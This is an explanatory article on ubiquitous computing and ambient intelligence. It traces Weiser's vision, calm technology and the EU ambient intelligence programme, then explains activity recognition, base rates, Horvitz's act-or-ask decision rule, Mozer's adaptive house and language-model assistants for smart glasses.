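# Ambient intelligence and ubiquitous computing: how AI built into everyday surroundings shapes behaviour

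## What are ubiquitous computing and ambient intelligence?

Ubiquitous computing is an approach to computer design that puts many networked machines in rooms, objects and clothing, where people use them without paying attention to the machines themselves. Ambient intelligence adds interfaces that recognise the people present, build profiles of them, and adapt to them or act on their behalf. Both began as research programmes. The computer scientist Mark Weiser coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, and the electronics company Philips came up with "ambient intelligence" ten years later. Current examples of these technologies include smart speakers, thermostats that learn a household's habits and cars that monitor their drivers.

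These systems act on what they sense in the places where people live and work, so they can change what people do there, either by design or as a side effect. The founding texts already contain many of the points for and against this.

### Hundreds of computers per room

Weiser's *The Computer for the 21st Century* presented the idea to readers of *Scientific American* in September 1991. The article begins, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," and gives writing as its example. People take in a street sign without noticing that they are reading, and literate societies print text even on sweet wrappers. Computers were far from disappearing in this way. Manufacturers had sold more than 50 million personal computers, but each was still a box that required its owner's attention and came with its own jargon.

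PARC's researchers built machines in three sizes to replace the personal computer. Tabs were about an inch across and worked like sticky notes or identity badges, pads were the size of a sheet of paper, and boards were wall displays about a yard wide. Weiser estimated how many of each an ordinary room would need by counting the surfaces there that already carry information. He found perhaps 100 or more at the inch scale (labels, book spines, clocks, thermostats), 10 or 20 at the page scale, and one or two the size of a board. He therefore aimed for hundreds of computers per room. Pads were not meant to have individual owners; Weiser wanted people to pick one up as they would scrap paper, and he considered a pad a failure if its user had to carry it around.

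Weiser thought location, along with scale, was a crucial design issue. A computer that can detect which room it is in can adapt what it does "without requiring even a hint of artificial intelligence". The working example was the active badge, a clip-on device from Olivetti's research laboratory in Cambridge that sent its wearer's identity by infrared to receivers around a building. Using little more than these badges, PARC's experimental system opened doors for the right people, forwarded telephone calls to wherever the recipient was, and filled in appointment diaries. The diary entries relied on the simple inference that several people who spend time in the same room are probably in a meeting, and that the meeting is probably about whatever files are on the room's display. Weiser concluded that ubiquitous computing needed no revolution in AI.

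The best-known passage of the article follows an office worker called Sal through a morning. Shortly before she gets up, her alarm clock detects her rolling over restlessly and asks, "Coffee?" She mumbles yes, and soon she can smell it. The clock recognises only the words yes and no. Later, a lost instruction manual beeps until Sal finds it behind some boxes in the garage, and a display in her car warns her of a traffic jam. The clock is the simplest device in the story. It senses something about a person, makes a guess from it, and acts on the guess, as every later system in this field does in some form.

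Weiser argued that hundreds of such machines could go unnoticed because people stop being aware of things they have learned well enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this effect "compiling", and the philosopher Michael Polanyi called it the "tacit dimension". Only then, Weiser argued, are people free to focus on their goals instead of the tool. He also compared the machines to electric motors. A factory around 1900 typically had one engine, which drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. Cheap small motors then went into each tool, and later several went into a single machine. By 1991 the shop manual of a typical car listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, and drivers had no reason to think about any of them.

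These two illustrations support slightly different claims. Readers stop noticing letters after years of practice and can look at them again at will, whereas drivers never learned about the motors because engineers put them out of sight. *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life* (Punie, 2003) distinguishes the physical disappearance of computing from its mental disappearance. A sensor in a ceiling disappears physically on the day somebody installs it, before anyone in the room has learned what it does. Whether it will also fade from awareness, as letters do for readers, is an empirical question. Weiser had analogies and a prototype office, but no experiments that tested it.

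Weiser warned that hundreds of networked computers in every room, all able to sense the people near them, could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy", and that a single rogue tab could record everything that happened around it. He proposed building in cryptography from the start, which protects data from outsiders but does little to protect employees from an employer who runs the badge system. Another version of Weiser's article includes a rule from Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world and no more, so that a burglar can still get in but always leaves the digital equivalent of fingerprints. Weiser also remarked, while discussing software updates, that it might be impossible to find all the computers in a room, which would make it hard to correct one of them.

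### Calm technology

Five years later Weiser and Brown (1996), in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, turned the point about attention into a design principle. They divided the history of computing by the ratio of people to machines. Many people had shared one mainframe, then each person had one PC, and in the coming era each person would use many computers. They expected the crossover from the PC to come between 2005 and 2020. So many machines would be unbearable if each one drew people's attention as insistently as pagers and email already did.

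Calm technology keeps information at the edge of attention until a person wants it. Weiser and Brown called that edge the periphery, meaning whatever people are attuned to without explicitly attending to it. A driver does not listen to the engine, for example, but notices at once if it makes an odd noise. Their main example was the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. She hung eight feet of plastic cord from a small motor in an office ceiling and connected the motor to the computer network, so that each passing bit of data made it twitch. The string jerked every few seconds when the network was quiet, and whirled and hummed when it was busy. People in the surrounding offices could tell how heavy the traffic was without looking at a screen. Weiser and Brown argued from examples throughout their essay and reported no measurements of whether this calmed anyone.

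Weiser and Brown also held that people take control of something when they move it from the periphery to the centre of their attention, and so "the individual, not the environment, must be in charge" of the movement. They liked offices with a window onto the corridor, through which a visitor can look in and leave, and disliked open-plan desks, where anyone hovering nearby compels a response. Sal's alarm clock does poorly by this standard because its sensors determine when it asks her a question, and she is still half asleep. The small light by her office door, which she programmed herself to blink when there is fresh coffee, does much better.

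### From Philips to the European Commission

In 1998 the board of Philips, a consumer electronics maker, commissioned a series of workshops on how the industry might move from devices "fragmented with features" to integrated, easy-to-use ones by about 2020. Aarts and Encarnação (2006), in *Into Ambient Intelligence*, tell this history partly from the inside, since Emile Aarts was a senior scientist at the company. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, in *The AMI innovation narrative*, study it from outside and trace the phrase "ambient intelligence" to a single presentation at Philips in June 1998. The company wanted computing to move from an "explicit, instructional model to an implicit, anticipatory one", in which systems in the home would infer what people wanted without instructions.

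The idea reached European policy through ISTAG, the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group, which advised the European Commission on research. In 1999 ISTAG called on Europe to start creating "an ambient intelligence landscape", and in May 2000 it commissioned scenarios of ordinary life in 2010. Some 35 experts took part, and Martin Schuurmans, a Philips executive, chaired the working group. Philips, which had coined the term, was therefore well placed in the exercise that brought it into public research funding.

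Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001), in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, compiled the results, and their characters live with a good deal more than a talking clock:

- Maria, on a business trip, walks through immigration without stopping while a device on her wrist handles the identity check. Her hotel room adjusts to her profile as she enters.
- Dimitrios wears a "Digital Me" that answers his calls in an imitation of his voice. It stalls his wife while it assesses whether her call is urgent enough to disturb his coffee break. He had meant to update its initial settings from time to time, and never did.
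- Carmen, walking to work, gets an alert that a wine she likes is on promotion, and adds it to her shopping. On her way home a city-wide system lowers the maximum speed of every motor vehicle because pollution has passed a threshold.
- Annette and Solomon study in a room that greets them, keeps records of their work and negotiates their timetable and homework.

Aarts and Encarnação list five features of ambient intelligence: electronics embedded throughout the environment, awareness of context (who is there, where, and in what situation), personalisation, adaptation through learning, and anticipation through reasoning. Weiser's badges already had the embedding and a simple form of context awareness. Personalisation, learning and anticipation also require a stored profile and software that draws conclusions from it. This is the main difference between the Sal and Dimitrios scenarios. Sal's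 clock acts only after Sal says yes, whereas Dimitrios's device deals with the caller first and then determines whether he needs to know. The two visions overlap somewhat, because Weiser also imagined a system that could name the designer of a suit a week after a customer had looked at it for a long time, which would require a record of the customer. In *Ambient Intelligence*, Sleep (2001), who helped with the ISTAG scenarios, called the vision an elaboration of Weiser's, with more stress on social and human factors.

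A larger departure from Weiser was that ambient intelligence depended on something close to a revolution in AI, which he had said was unnecessary. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon conclude that the promise of intelligence largely failed, though they wrote before there were assistants built on large language models. Their visit to Philips's laboratories suggests why. A prototype shop window there tracked a shopper's gaze and displayed the shoes he or she was looking at. But one of the laboratory's researchers pointed out that people often shop in pairs, and the tracker could not tell whose eyes to follow.

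Early writing on ambient intelligence made strong promises about user control. Ducatel and colleagues held that the public would accept the technology only if ordinary people could control it, with the "off-switch" within reach, because it "could very easily acquire an aspect of 'them controlling us'". Four years later the editorial of an engineering journal's special issue, *Ambient Intelligence* (2005), placed the user "in complete control of the augmented environment". The same editorial looks forward to technology that interprets users' intentions for itself. It also introduces a paper by Eng, Douglas and Verschure on an exhibit at the 2002 Swiss National Exhibition. The exhibit learned which cues would guide visitors in a chosen direction, and it induced many of them to move towards a part of the space that people normally avoided. Although the exhibit was harmless, it is hard to see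 how those visitors were in complete control of the environment.

Ambient intelligence was the key concept of the Commission's information society programme for 2002 to 2006. Punie puts the programme's budget at €3.6 billion over four years, out of €16 billion for European framework research as a whole, and Aarts and Encarnação give €3.7 billion. *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, described it as the largest allocation in the budget. The programme paid for many kinds of information technology research, so these figures are best read as an upper limit on its spending on ambient intelligence. Punie adds that Microsoft alone was spending a similar sum on research and development every year, which is about four times the European programme's annual rate.

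### The overlapping names

Punie counts at least eight labels for roughly this field, including sentient, proactive and disappearing computing, and notes that Americans tended to say "ubiquitous" where Europeans said "ambient". Pervasive computing was IBM's term and now means the same as ubiquitous computing. The Internet of Things refers to the hardware, meaning everyday objects fitted with sensors, processors and network connections. It includes a networked fridge even if the fridge doesn't respond to anyone. A kitchen whose devices sense the people in it and respond is a smart environment, a term that also covers workplaces, shops, vehicles and streets. If the kitchen also keeps a profile of each household member and acts on it, it is an example of ambient intelligence. A system that acts or speaks without a request, as Sal's clock does, is proactive.

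### What the systems do to people

Coffee comes up three times in Weiser's story. The clock offers it to Sal. On the drive to work, a display shows her a new food shop on a side street, and she takes the next exit to get a cup and avoid the traffic jam. At the office, the light by the door blinks and she heads for the coffee machine. All three are cases of behavioural shaping, which means any change in what people do that results from how a system informs, prompts, restricts or acts for them, whether or not anyone intended the change. The definition is deliberately wide. It covers help that Sal is glad of, as well as the new shop's place on her display, though Weiser does not say who arranged that or whether the shop paid.

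User agency is a person's capacity to form intentions and carry them out in the surroundings they use. The traffic display adds to Sal's agency by letting her avoid a jam she could not have seen. Personal autonomy means governing one's life by goals and reasons that one accepts as one's own. In this sense, only people have autonomy, although engineers often call machines autonomous. Technology can affect agency and autonomy differently. Suppose Sal had resolved to give up coffee. She could still decline the clock's offer or get the coffee she asked for, so her agency would be intact, but a question that catches her half asleep every morning would work against a goal she had set herself. A clock she had programmed to refuse coffee requests before nine would remove an option but might serve her autonomy.

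Oversight is the ability of users, owners, regulators or independent researchers to observe, question, correct and stop a system. Sal has a little oversight because her "no" is an override, a way to cancel what a system has done or is about to do. But her clock recognises only two words, so it lacks intelligibility: she cannot ask it what it sensed or why it spoke. Her neighbours are worse off because they are bystanders, people sensed by a device that they neither own nor chose to use. One of Sal's windows displays electronic trails of their comings and goings that morning. Weiser mentions "privacy conventions" that keep video off the display, but does not say who agreed to them.

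### A future that had already arrived

Well into the 2000s, researchers were citing the 1991 article as a description of what was about to happen. In *Divining a Digital Future*, the computer scientist Paul Dourish and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell treat this vision as a mythology, meaning a story that motivates a field and shapes what it values, not necessarily a false one. They had argued earlier that the story kept researchers focused on the near future, so they failed to notice the ubiquitous computing that people were already living with.

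Their examples were Singapore and South Korea. By the end of 2004 more than nine in ten Singaporeans had a mobile phone, and since 1998 an electronic system had charged drivers a varying toll to enter the business district, so people chose routes by the price on a roadside board. In South Korea most households were online, yet many people still went out to gaming parlours because they thought of home as private and games as sociable. The technology in both countries was far from seamless, with clashing standards and patchy coverage, and people put up with the gaps or found uses for them. Dourish and Bell think all infrastructure is like this, even when it is old, and Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon cite them for the view that completely seamless infrastructure is an unachievable myth.

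A defender of Weiser could object that a phone is the kind of single, absorbing box he hoped to get rid of. Weiser and Brown counted any computer that "fully engages or occupies you" as a personal computer, so by their definition a city full of phones is still in the PC era. The objection seems right about phones but is weaker against the toll system, which sensed vehicles, charged their owners and altered their routes without anyone sitting down at a computer. It also doesn't address the part of the argument that matters most for questions of control. Dourish and Bell pointed out that as long as ubiquitous computing is always about to arrive, researchers can treat problems in existing systems as implementation details for somebody else to fix later.

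## How does an environment sense people and decide to act?

Sal's alarm clock makes a single pass: it detects movement, guesses that she is waking up and offers coffee. Designers of later systems wanted them to learn as well, which turns the pass into a loop. A house that controls its own hall light at night would go through six steps:

1. Sensors record physical events. A motion detector in the hall fires at 2:10 a.m.
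2. Software turns the signals into features, meaning quantities a model can use, such as the time of night and the seconds since the bedroom door opened.
3. A model infers an activity or a need from the features, usually as a probability. It might give an 85% chance that the resident is on the way to the bathroom.
4. A decision rule selects an action, such as turning the light on dimly or leaving it off.
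5. The sensors record the response. The resident turns the light up, switches it off or leaves it alone.
6. The software updates the model, and the next night starts from the new version.

*Ambient Intelligence*, a 2009 survey by Cook, Augusto and Jakkula, compares a system that senses, reasons and acts to an "electronic butler". Most of the sensors in such a system cannot identify who is in the hall, as a human butler could.

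### From sensors to context

A motion sensor detects movement but cannot identify who or what moved. Radio tags identify their wearers, but a tag reader in a door frame may also register somebody who only walks close to the door. Designers can fix this by adding a motion sensor on each side. Cameras and microphones can recognise faces and voices, but they intrude more on privacy. Many designers of home systems therefore choose the simplest sensors available. In *Activity Recognition Using Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models on Home Environments Using Binary Sensors*, Ordóñez, de Toledo and Sanchis (2013) used motion detectors, switches on doors and cupboards, and a float that detects toilet flushes, because these were easy to install and nobody had to wear them.

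Engineers call the resulting information context. *Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) gives the standard definition: "any information that can be used to characterise the situation of an entity". Dey counts anyone or anything that matters when someone uses an application as an entity, so the term covers places and objects as well as people, and also the user and the application itself. Earlier definitions listed examples, such as location and nearby people, so designers could not use them to decide whether something unlisted was context. Dey calls a system context-aware if it uses context to provide information or services relevant to the user's task. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of systems that act without a request, still uses Dey's definition.

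Dey tests the definition on an electronic tour guide for an indoor site. He counts the presence of companions as context, because people travelling together may want to see different things from people on their own, but he excludes the weather because the tour is indoors. Excluding the weather seems too hasty, since rain drives people into museums and a guide that steered visitors away from crowded rooms could use the forecast. A designer can use the definition to judge whether a piece of information is context, but the judgement still depends on how well the designer has foreseen the situation.

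Dey and Abowd's earlier paper, *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, identified location, identity, activity and time as the primary kinds of context, partly because they lead to other facts. Once a system has a person's identity, for example, it can look up a phone number, a birth date or a list of friends. Dey and Abowd also acknowledged that the understanding in such a system comes from its designer. A guide displays a description when a visitor approaches an exhibit because the designer assumed that people who approach an exhibit are interested in it, and wrote a rule to match. The software follows that rule without working out whether the visitor is interested, so it also displays the description to someone heading for the bench beside the exhibit.

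### Recognising activities with a hidden Markov model

Location and time are fairly easy to measure. Activity is harder, because no sensor measures "having breakfast". A hidden Markov model, one of the classic tools for the job, treats the activity as a hidden state and the sensor events as clues to it. Ordóñez and colleagues divide the day into slices of 60 seconds, so that each minute has one activity and one set of sensor readings. The model then needs three kinds of probability:

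- Initial probabilities give the chance of each activity in the first minute.
- Transition probabilities give the chance that one activity follows another from one minute to the next.
- Emission probabilities give the chance that each sensor fires during a given activity.

An invented example shows how transition and emission probabilities combine. Suppose the resident was making breakfast a minute ago, and now the fridge door opens. The fridge opens in 20% of the minutes people spend making breakfast and in 30% of the minutes they spend getting a drink, so the event alone is slight evidence for the drink. But a person making breakfast has an 80% chance of still doing so a minute later and only a 2% chance of having switched to getting a drink. Multiplying the two probabilities for each activity gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for breakfast and 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for the drink, so breakfast is about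 27 times as likely.

For a whole day, the model multiplies these terms together for every minute. Writing y for the activities and x for the sensor readings, the joint probability is

p(y, x) = p(y₁) p(x₁ | y₁) × ∏ p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | yₜ),

where the product runs from the second minute to the last. Recognition means finding the sequence of activities that makes this number as large as possible. A standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds it without trying every sequence. Because it scores whole sequences, evidence from 8:05 can change the label for 8:00.

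The model makes some plainly false assumptions. It assumes that the next activity depends only on the current one, so a person who has slept for eight hours is no more likely to wake in the next minute than one who has just fallen asleep. It also assumes that sensors are independent of one another within an activity, so opening the fridge has no bearing on opening the cupboard next to it. Engineers accept the second assumption because the alternative needs too much data. A home with 14 on-off sensors has 16,384 possible combinations of readings, and without the assumption a model would need a probability for each combination under every activity, instead of just 14 probabilities per activity.

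Ordóñez and colleagues tested such models on records from five homes, each with one resident and 12 to 23 sensors, covering 12 to 22 days. They trained each model on all days but one, tested it on the remaining day, and repeated this for every day. They scored the models with the F-measure, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real occurrences detected, and they gave rare activities the same weight as common ones. The plain hidden Markov model averaged between 40% and 66%, depending on the home. A hybrid that replaced the independence assumption with a separate classifier averaged between 56% and 76%.

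The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of model. In one apartment, the plain model scored 41% when given each sensor's current state and 72% when given whether that state had just changed, probably because a door left open keeps producing the same reading for hours, whatever the resident is doing. But no combination of model and features was best in every home. In another home, the hybrid scored 79% with current states and 64% with changes.

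The probabilities usually come from counting events that residents or observers have labelled minute by minute. *In-Home Activity Recognition*, a 2014 article on the same family of models, notes that these models need new labels for every new home, and that labelling is expensive, slow and intrusive for the person being monitored. Residents who chose simple sensors for privacy may therefore have to record their showers and toilet visits to make the sensors useful.

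Researchers have since tried neural networks and, more recently, language models, but the sensor data remain ambiguous. In *TRACE*, Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person sitting at a dining table, whom a system may record as eating when they are working or reading. Their system uses a language model to check each guess against the time of day, the preceding activities and the resident's routines. They report better accuracy on complex activities and fewer implausible jumps between labels. The system still contains some blunt rules. If the last event came from a sensor at the entrance and nothing else fires for three minutes, it records the resident as out, though a person who came home and collapsed in the hall could satisfy the same rule. The survey *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes large pretrained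 models for smart-home data as still at an early stage, behind those for wearable devices.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Reported accuracy can be misleading for these systems, because people spend most of their time on very few activities. In one of the apartments that Ordóñez and colleagues studied, the resident was out or asleep for 88% of the recorded minutes, so a program that got those two right and recognised nothing else would be 88% accurate. In *Accurate activity recognition in a home setting* (2008), Van Kasteren and colleagues used 28 days of data from a home. They identified the activity correctly in 95.6% of time slices, but their class accuracy, which gives each activity equal weight, was 79.4%.

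Rarity has a worse effect on alerts. An invented system, for example, checks once a minute for heaters left on in rooms people have finished using, and 2% of its checks involve a real case. Its detector has 95% sensitivity, so it catches 95% of real cases, and 95% specificity, so it stays silent on 95% of checks where nothing is wrong. In 10,000 checks, or just under a week, there will be 200 real cases, of which the detector will catch 190. It will also raise false alerts on 5% of the other 9,800 checks, or 490. Only 190 of its 680 alerts, about 28%, will be right.

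The detector is still informative, since an alert raises the probability of a forgotten heater from 2% to 28%. But most alerts are false because there are far more occasions when no heater has been forgotten. An engineer would have to raise the specificity from 95% to slightly over 99% to make two thirds of the alerts correct. The 2% is also high compared with how often some activities occurred in the five homes, where showering took up between 0.24% and 0.7% of the minutes, and using the toilet between 0.27% and 0.76%.

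A second check can help. If the detector raises another alert a minute later, and its errors in the two minutes are independent, the probability of a forgotten heater rises to about 88%. The errors usually won't be independent, though. If a motion sensor misses a resident who is reading quietly at 8:00, it will probably miss them again at 8:01.

### Act, ask or do nothing

A system needs more than a probability of 28% to decide whether to switch the heater off. By Lee's definition, a system that predicts well but cannot choose whether and how to act is not yet proactive. The most influential rule for choosing comes from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, whose *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is about software in which either the user or the program can take the first step. His rule compares the expected value of acting with that of not acting.

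Let p be the probability that the need is real. B is the benefit of a right action, meaning how much better off the user is if the system acts on a real need than if it does nothing. C is the cost of a wrong action, meaning how much worse off the user is if the system acts when there is no need. Acting is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

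Horvitz states the rule with four values, one for each combination of whether the system acts and whether the action is needed. B and C are each the difference between two of these values.

If switching off a forgotten heater has a benefit of 1, and switching one off while somebody is sitting beside it has a harm of 2, the threshold for acting is 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. At 28%, the system should leave the heater on, even though its detector is "95% accurate" in both senses.

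Horvitz's third option is to ask. A question is usually worth a little less than the right action, because the user has to answer it, but a needless question does much less harm than a wrong action. Suppose a message to the resident's phone is worth 0.8 if the heater really is forgotten and costs 0.2 if it is not. The options then compare as follows:

| Option | Value if the need is real | Value if it is not | Expected value at p = 0.28 |
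|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the heater off | +1 | −2 | −1.16 |
| Ask the resident | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.08 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is the best option by a small margin. With these values, the system should do nothing below a probability of 20%, ask between 20% and 90%, and act only above 90%. Without the option of asking, the threshold for acting was two thirds. It is higher now because the system can ask instead of risking a wrong action. Mutlu still taught the rule to interaction design students in 2026, as a choice between "act, ask, or wait", where waiting includes silently gathering more information.

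The margin in the example is fragile. A system that sent a message for each of its 680 alerts would bother the resident nearly 100 times a day, mostly for no reason, and the hundredth needless question is more annoying than the first. If the penalty for a needless question rose from 0.2 to a little over 0.31, silence would be the best choice. Horvitz allows for such changes. The threshold should rise when a user is concentrating, because an interruption does more harm, and fall when a user is in a hurry, because they lose more without help.

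Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program. LookOut read each message the user opened, estimated the probability that the user would want to make an appointment, and then opened the calendar, offered to open it, or did nothing. If it could not identify a time, it displayed the whole week, on the principle that it is better to do less, correctly, than to guess. It also delayed its offers, after a study of several users found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

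LookOut's developers trained its classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. Few inboxes contain such a high proportion of invitations, so unless someone corrects for the difference, the classifier will overestimate how often its help is wanted. This is the base-rate problem again. The rule is only as good as its inputs, and p is often the easiest to check because B and C are judgements about what matters to a person. Horvitz defines B and C by value to the user, but the same calculation would work with value to a shop.

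### The Neural Network House

In the 1990s, Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, equipped a real home to sense its residents, decide what to do and act. *The Neural Network House* (Mozer, 1998) describes the building, a three-room schoolhouse near Boulder dating from 1905. Builders renovating it in 1992 installed nearly five miles of low-voltage wire to carry sensor data. Mozer thought home automation had failed to catch on because people had to program it, and most did not want to program even a video recorder. He wanted his house to program itself from data on its residents' behaviour.

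The control system was called ACHE, for adaptive control of home environments. It received the light level, temperature, sound level and movement in each room, the state of every door and window, the weather outside, and the prices of gas and electricity. It controlled 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, two electric space heaters, the water heater and the gas furnace. Because motion sensors miss people who are sitting still, ACHE treated a room as occupied until it detected movement in an adjacent room that had been empty.

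ACHE had two aims, comfort and low energy use. Either would have been trivial alone, since a house could keep every room at a pleasant temperature all the time or turn everything off. Mozer combined them by adding a discomfort cost, d, and an energy cost, e, at each time step, and having the system look for the policy with the lowest expected long-run average of d + e. The two costs needed a common unit, so Mozer used dollars. Energy already has a price, and for discomfort he introduced what he called a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor".

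*The Neurothermostat*, by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, describes a heating controller that weighed the resident's discomfort against the cost of running the furnace. It assumed that a day in a house 5°C too cold would cost the resident between one and three hours of productive work, at $28 an hour. The cost of discomfort grew with the square of the temperature error, ignoring the first degree, and was zero when nobody was home. A room 3°C too cold cost between 19 and 56 cents an hour, while the furnace cost 71 cents an hour to run. Every ten minutes, the controller used a forecast of when the resident would be home to search through on-off sequences for the next two hours, then carried out the first step of the one with the lowest combined cost.

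They compared it with three ordinary policies, using eight months of records of when the house's single resident was in. The figures are average daily costs, energy and discomfort together:

| Heating policy | One hour of lost work | Three hours of lost work |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5°C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Warm only when someone is home | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timed to usual departures and returns | $8.12 | $9.74 |

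The Neurothermostat beat the best alternative by about 10% in both columns. However, this was a simulation in which it was always 0°C outside and the controller had a perfect model of the house and the resident's comfort. Only the resident's comings and goings were uncertain, so a real house would probably save less. The saving is in the combined cost, and the three researchers warn against reading it as a lower heating bill.

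The ranking of the other policies depends on the price put on misery. Heating the house only when someone is home beats a constant temperature in the first column. It loses in the second because the resident always comes back to a cold house. Nobody measured whether the right figure was one hour or three. Mozer's alternative was to adjust the conversion factor over several months according to how much the residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity, which would at least have tied it to their behaviour.

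### Learning from corrections

ACHE learned residents' lighting preferences from how they used the switches. When a resident first entered a room, it left the light off, on the initial assumption that the resident had no preference. If the resident turned the light on, the system recorded a discomfort penalty for leaving it off, and on the next visit it tried the lowest of 16 brightness levels. Each time the resident turned the light up, it tried a higher level on the following visit. After three or four visits, it had usually reached a level that the resident didn't change. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the penalty for each action in each situation and revises the estimate based on what happens.

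*Lessons From An Adaptive House*, a later set of slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, also gives explicit prices. Electricity cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each light that a resident adjusted by hand counted as one cent of discomfort. One correction therefore counted as much as running a 100-watt light for about 83 minutes.

Living in the house exposed problems that might not have appeared in a demonstration. Lights that only responded to motion did not work, and ACHE's own equipment was slow. The team added a neural network that ran four times a second and predicted which rooms someone would enter within the next two seconds, so that the lights could come on in time. They recorded the lighting costs between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. for about three months.

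The system's builders judged even the prototype "on balance a win". Their judgement covers their own system in one house, so it is weak evidence about how other households would fare. Their finding that daily life contains usable patterns is more convincing. People told Mozer that their schedules were too irregular to predict, but he pointed out that someone who is not home at 3 a.m. is unlikely to be home at 4 a.m., and a heating controller can use even that. The slides also list "mutual adaptation" as a lesson, because the residents adjusted to the house too. Two other lessons are in tension, since designers should hide the interface but residents benefit from information about the consequences of their choices, such as turning up the thermostat.

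### What silence means

ACHE also ran what Mozer describes as tests of the inhabitant. It occasionally set a light lower than the level it had estimated to be best. If nobody turned the light up, ACHE lowered its estimate of the dimmer setting's cost, and eventually that setting became the usual one.

But a resident who leaves a light alone may like the dimmer setting, may dislike it but not enough to get up, or may not have noticed it. ACHE recorded all three as zero discomfort. Residents correct a light only if it bothers them more than walking to the switch does, so moving the switch to the far wall would make the same residents appear to prefer dimmer rooms. A guest who does not know that the house is learning, or who feels awkward about touching the controls, would appear satisfied with any setting.

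The tests also tried only lower light levels, and silence counted in favour of the lower level, so the process tends towards the dimmest light that residents will put up with. Mozer calls this the "lowest acceptable intensity". It is a reasonable target for saving energy, but it is different from the brightness a resident would choose, and the data do not distinguish the two.

LookOut had a similar difficulty. It continued to learn from its user's behaviour, saving a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading it. A user who wrote the appointment in a paper diary, or opened the calendar too late, would have given it a misleading example. When LookOut asked a question and got no reply, it withdrew with an apologetic gesture. The user might have been uninterested or just busy, and a system that treats both as a refusal will learn to stop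 offering help to busy people.

Acting also destroys some of the evidence about what people would do themselves. Once a house turns on the light before a resident reaches the room, it can no longer detect whether the resident would have done so. Later versions of the model are then trained on behaviour that earlier versions helped to produce. Asking the resident would settle some cases but cause more interruptions. LookOut's manual mode suggests another solution, although Horvitz did not present it as one. In this mode, LookOut could display a small red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted, and leave the action to the user. A house that ran this way for a few weeks could compare its predictions with what residents did unaided, but they would have to work the switches themselves in the meantime.

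## What have language models added to homes, glasses and wearables?

Mozer's house could learn how bright its residents wanted the hall light, but it could not learn new kinds of action, such as ordering a bulb. Its engineers had fixed what it could sense and do, and learning only changed how it responded to what it sensed. Lee notes that many context-aware systems are also limited to predefined behaviours.

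Large language models loosen both restrictions. They learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and multimodal versions also process images and sound. Molinari and Ciravegna (2025) explain in *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* that a multimodal model receives patches of a picture and pieces of audio in the same form as words, as lists of numbers, and processes them all together. It can therefore describe a scene that no designer anticipated and hold a conversation about it. In one of the studies below, a participant wearing camera glasses used a model to troubleshoot a stuck rice cooker lid, a problem for which nobody had written a rule.

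Ordinary software around the model provides its memory and lets it act. The model retains nothing between sessions, so a program stores past exchanges and copies the useful ones into the model's context window, the limited amount of material it can process at once. When the history outgrows the window, the program summarises it or selects from it, usually by how recent, relevant and important each memory is. To act, the model uses tools, which are other programs such as a timetable lookup or a web browser. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the software runs it, and the result returns to the model as text. A system that chains such steps towards a goal is called an agent.

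The designer's list still applies in part, since an agent can use only the tools that somebody has connected to it. But a web browser alone allows far more actions than the 22 banks of lights in Mozer's house. Language models also introduce a new kind of error. Lee notes that they sometimes produce output that the sensor evidence does not support. A faulty motion sensor might turn on a light in an empty room, whereas a model that misreads a picture can fluently describe something that isn't there and then act on that description.

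### ProAgent: help without a request

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ProAgent*, describe an assistant for augmented-reality glasses, which display text over the wearer's view. They published it in December 2025 and have since revised the paper. Their main engineering problem was the camera. Running it constantly takes too much power and computation for a pair of glasses, but when they took pictures less often, the system missed moments when people needed help, mostly while they were moving around. ProAgent deals with this in six steps:

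1. The motion sensor, microphone and GPS stay on all the time, and the camera takes one picture a minute. When the wearer is moving, or is near a place such as a shop, station, restaurant or museum, the camera switches to a picture every five seconds.
2. Software turns the other readings into text. This includes the names of nearby places, whether the wearer is moving, a transcript of any conversation, and a short history of recent situations and messages.
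3. An object detector guesses the type of scene from the things in view, and the software retrieves the wearer's stored preferences for that type. These are plain sentences such as "I am price-sensitive".
4. A vision-language model receives the picture and the text. It first writes a description of what the wearer seems to be doing, and then predicts whether they need help. If not, ProAgent stays silent. If so, the model chooses from 20 tools, such as price comparison or public transport times, and drafts a message from the results.
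5. Two checks can still block the message. One compares successive pictures to test whether the wearer is looking steadily at something or just walking past it. The other blocks messages that closely resemble a recent one.
6. The prediction from step 4 also controls the camera, which stays at the fast rate while the wearer seems to need help and otherwise returns to the slow one. The software then ignores a repeat of the same cue for 20 seconds. Without this pause, a long walk would keep switching the camera back to the fast rate.

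The wearer can also give spoken feedback. If they say they don't care about the buses at a particular stop, for example, a language model writes a new preference tied to that location.

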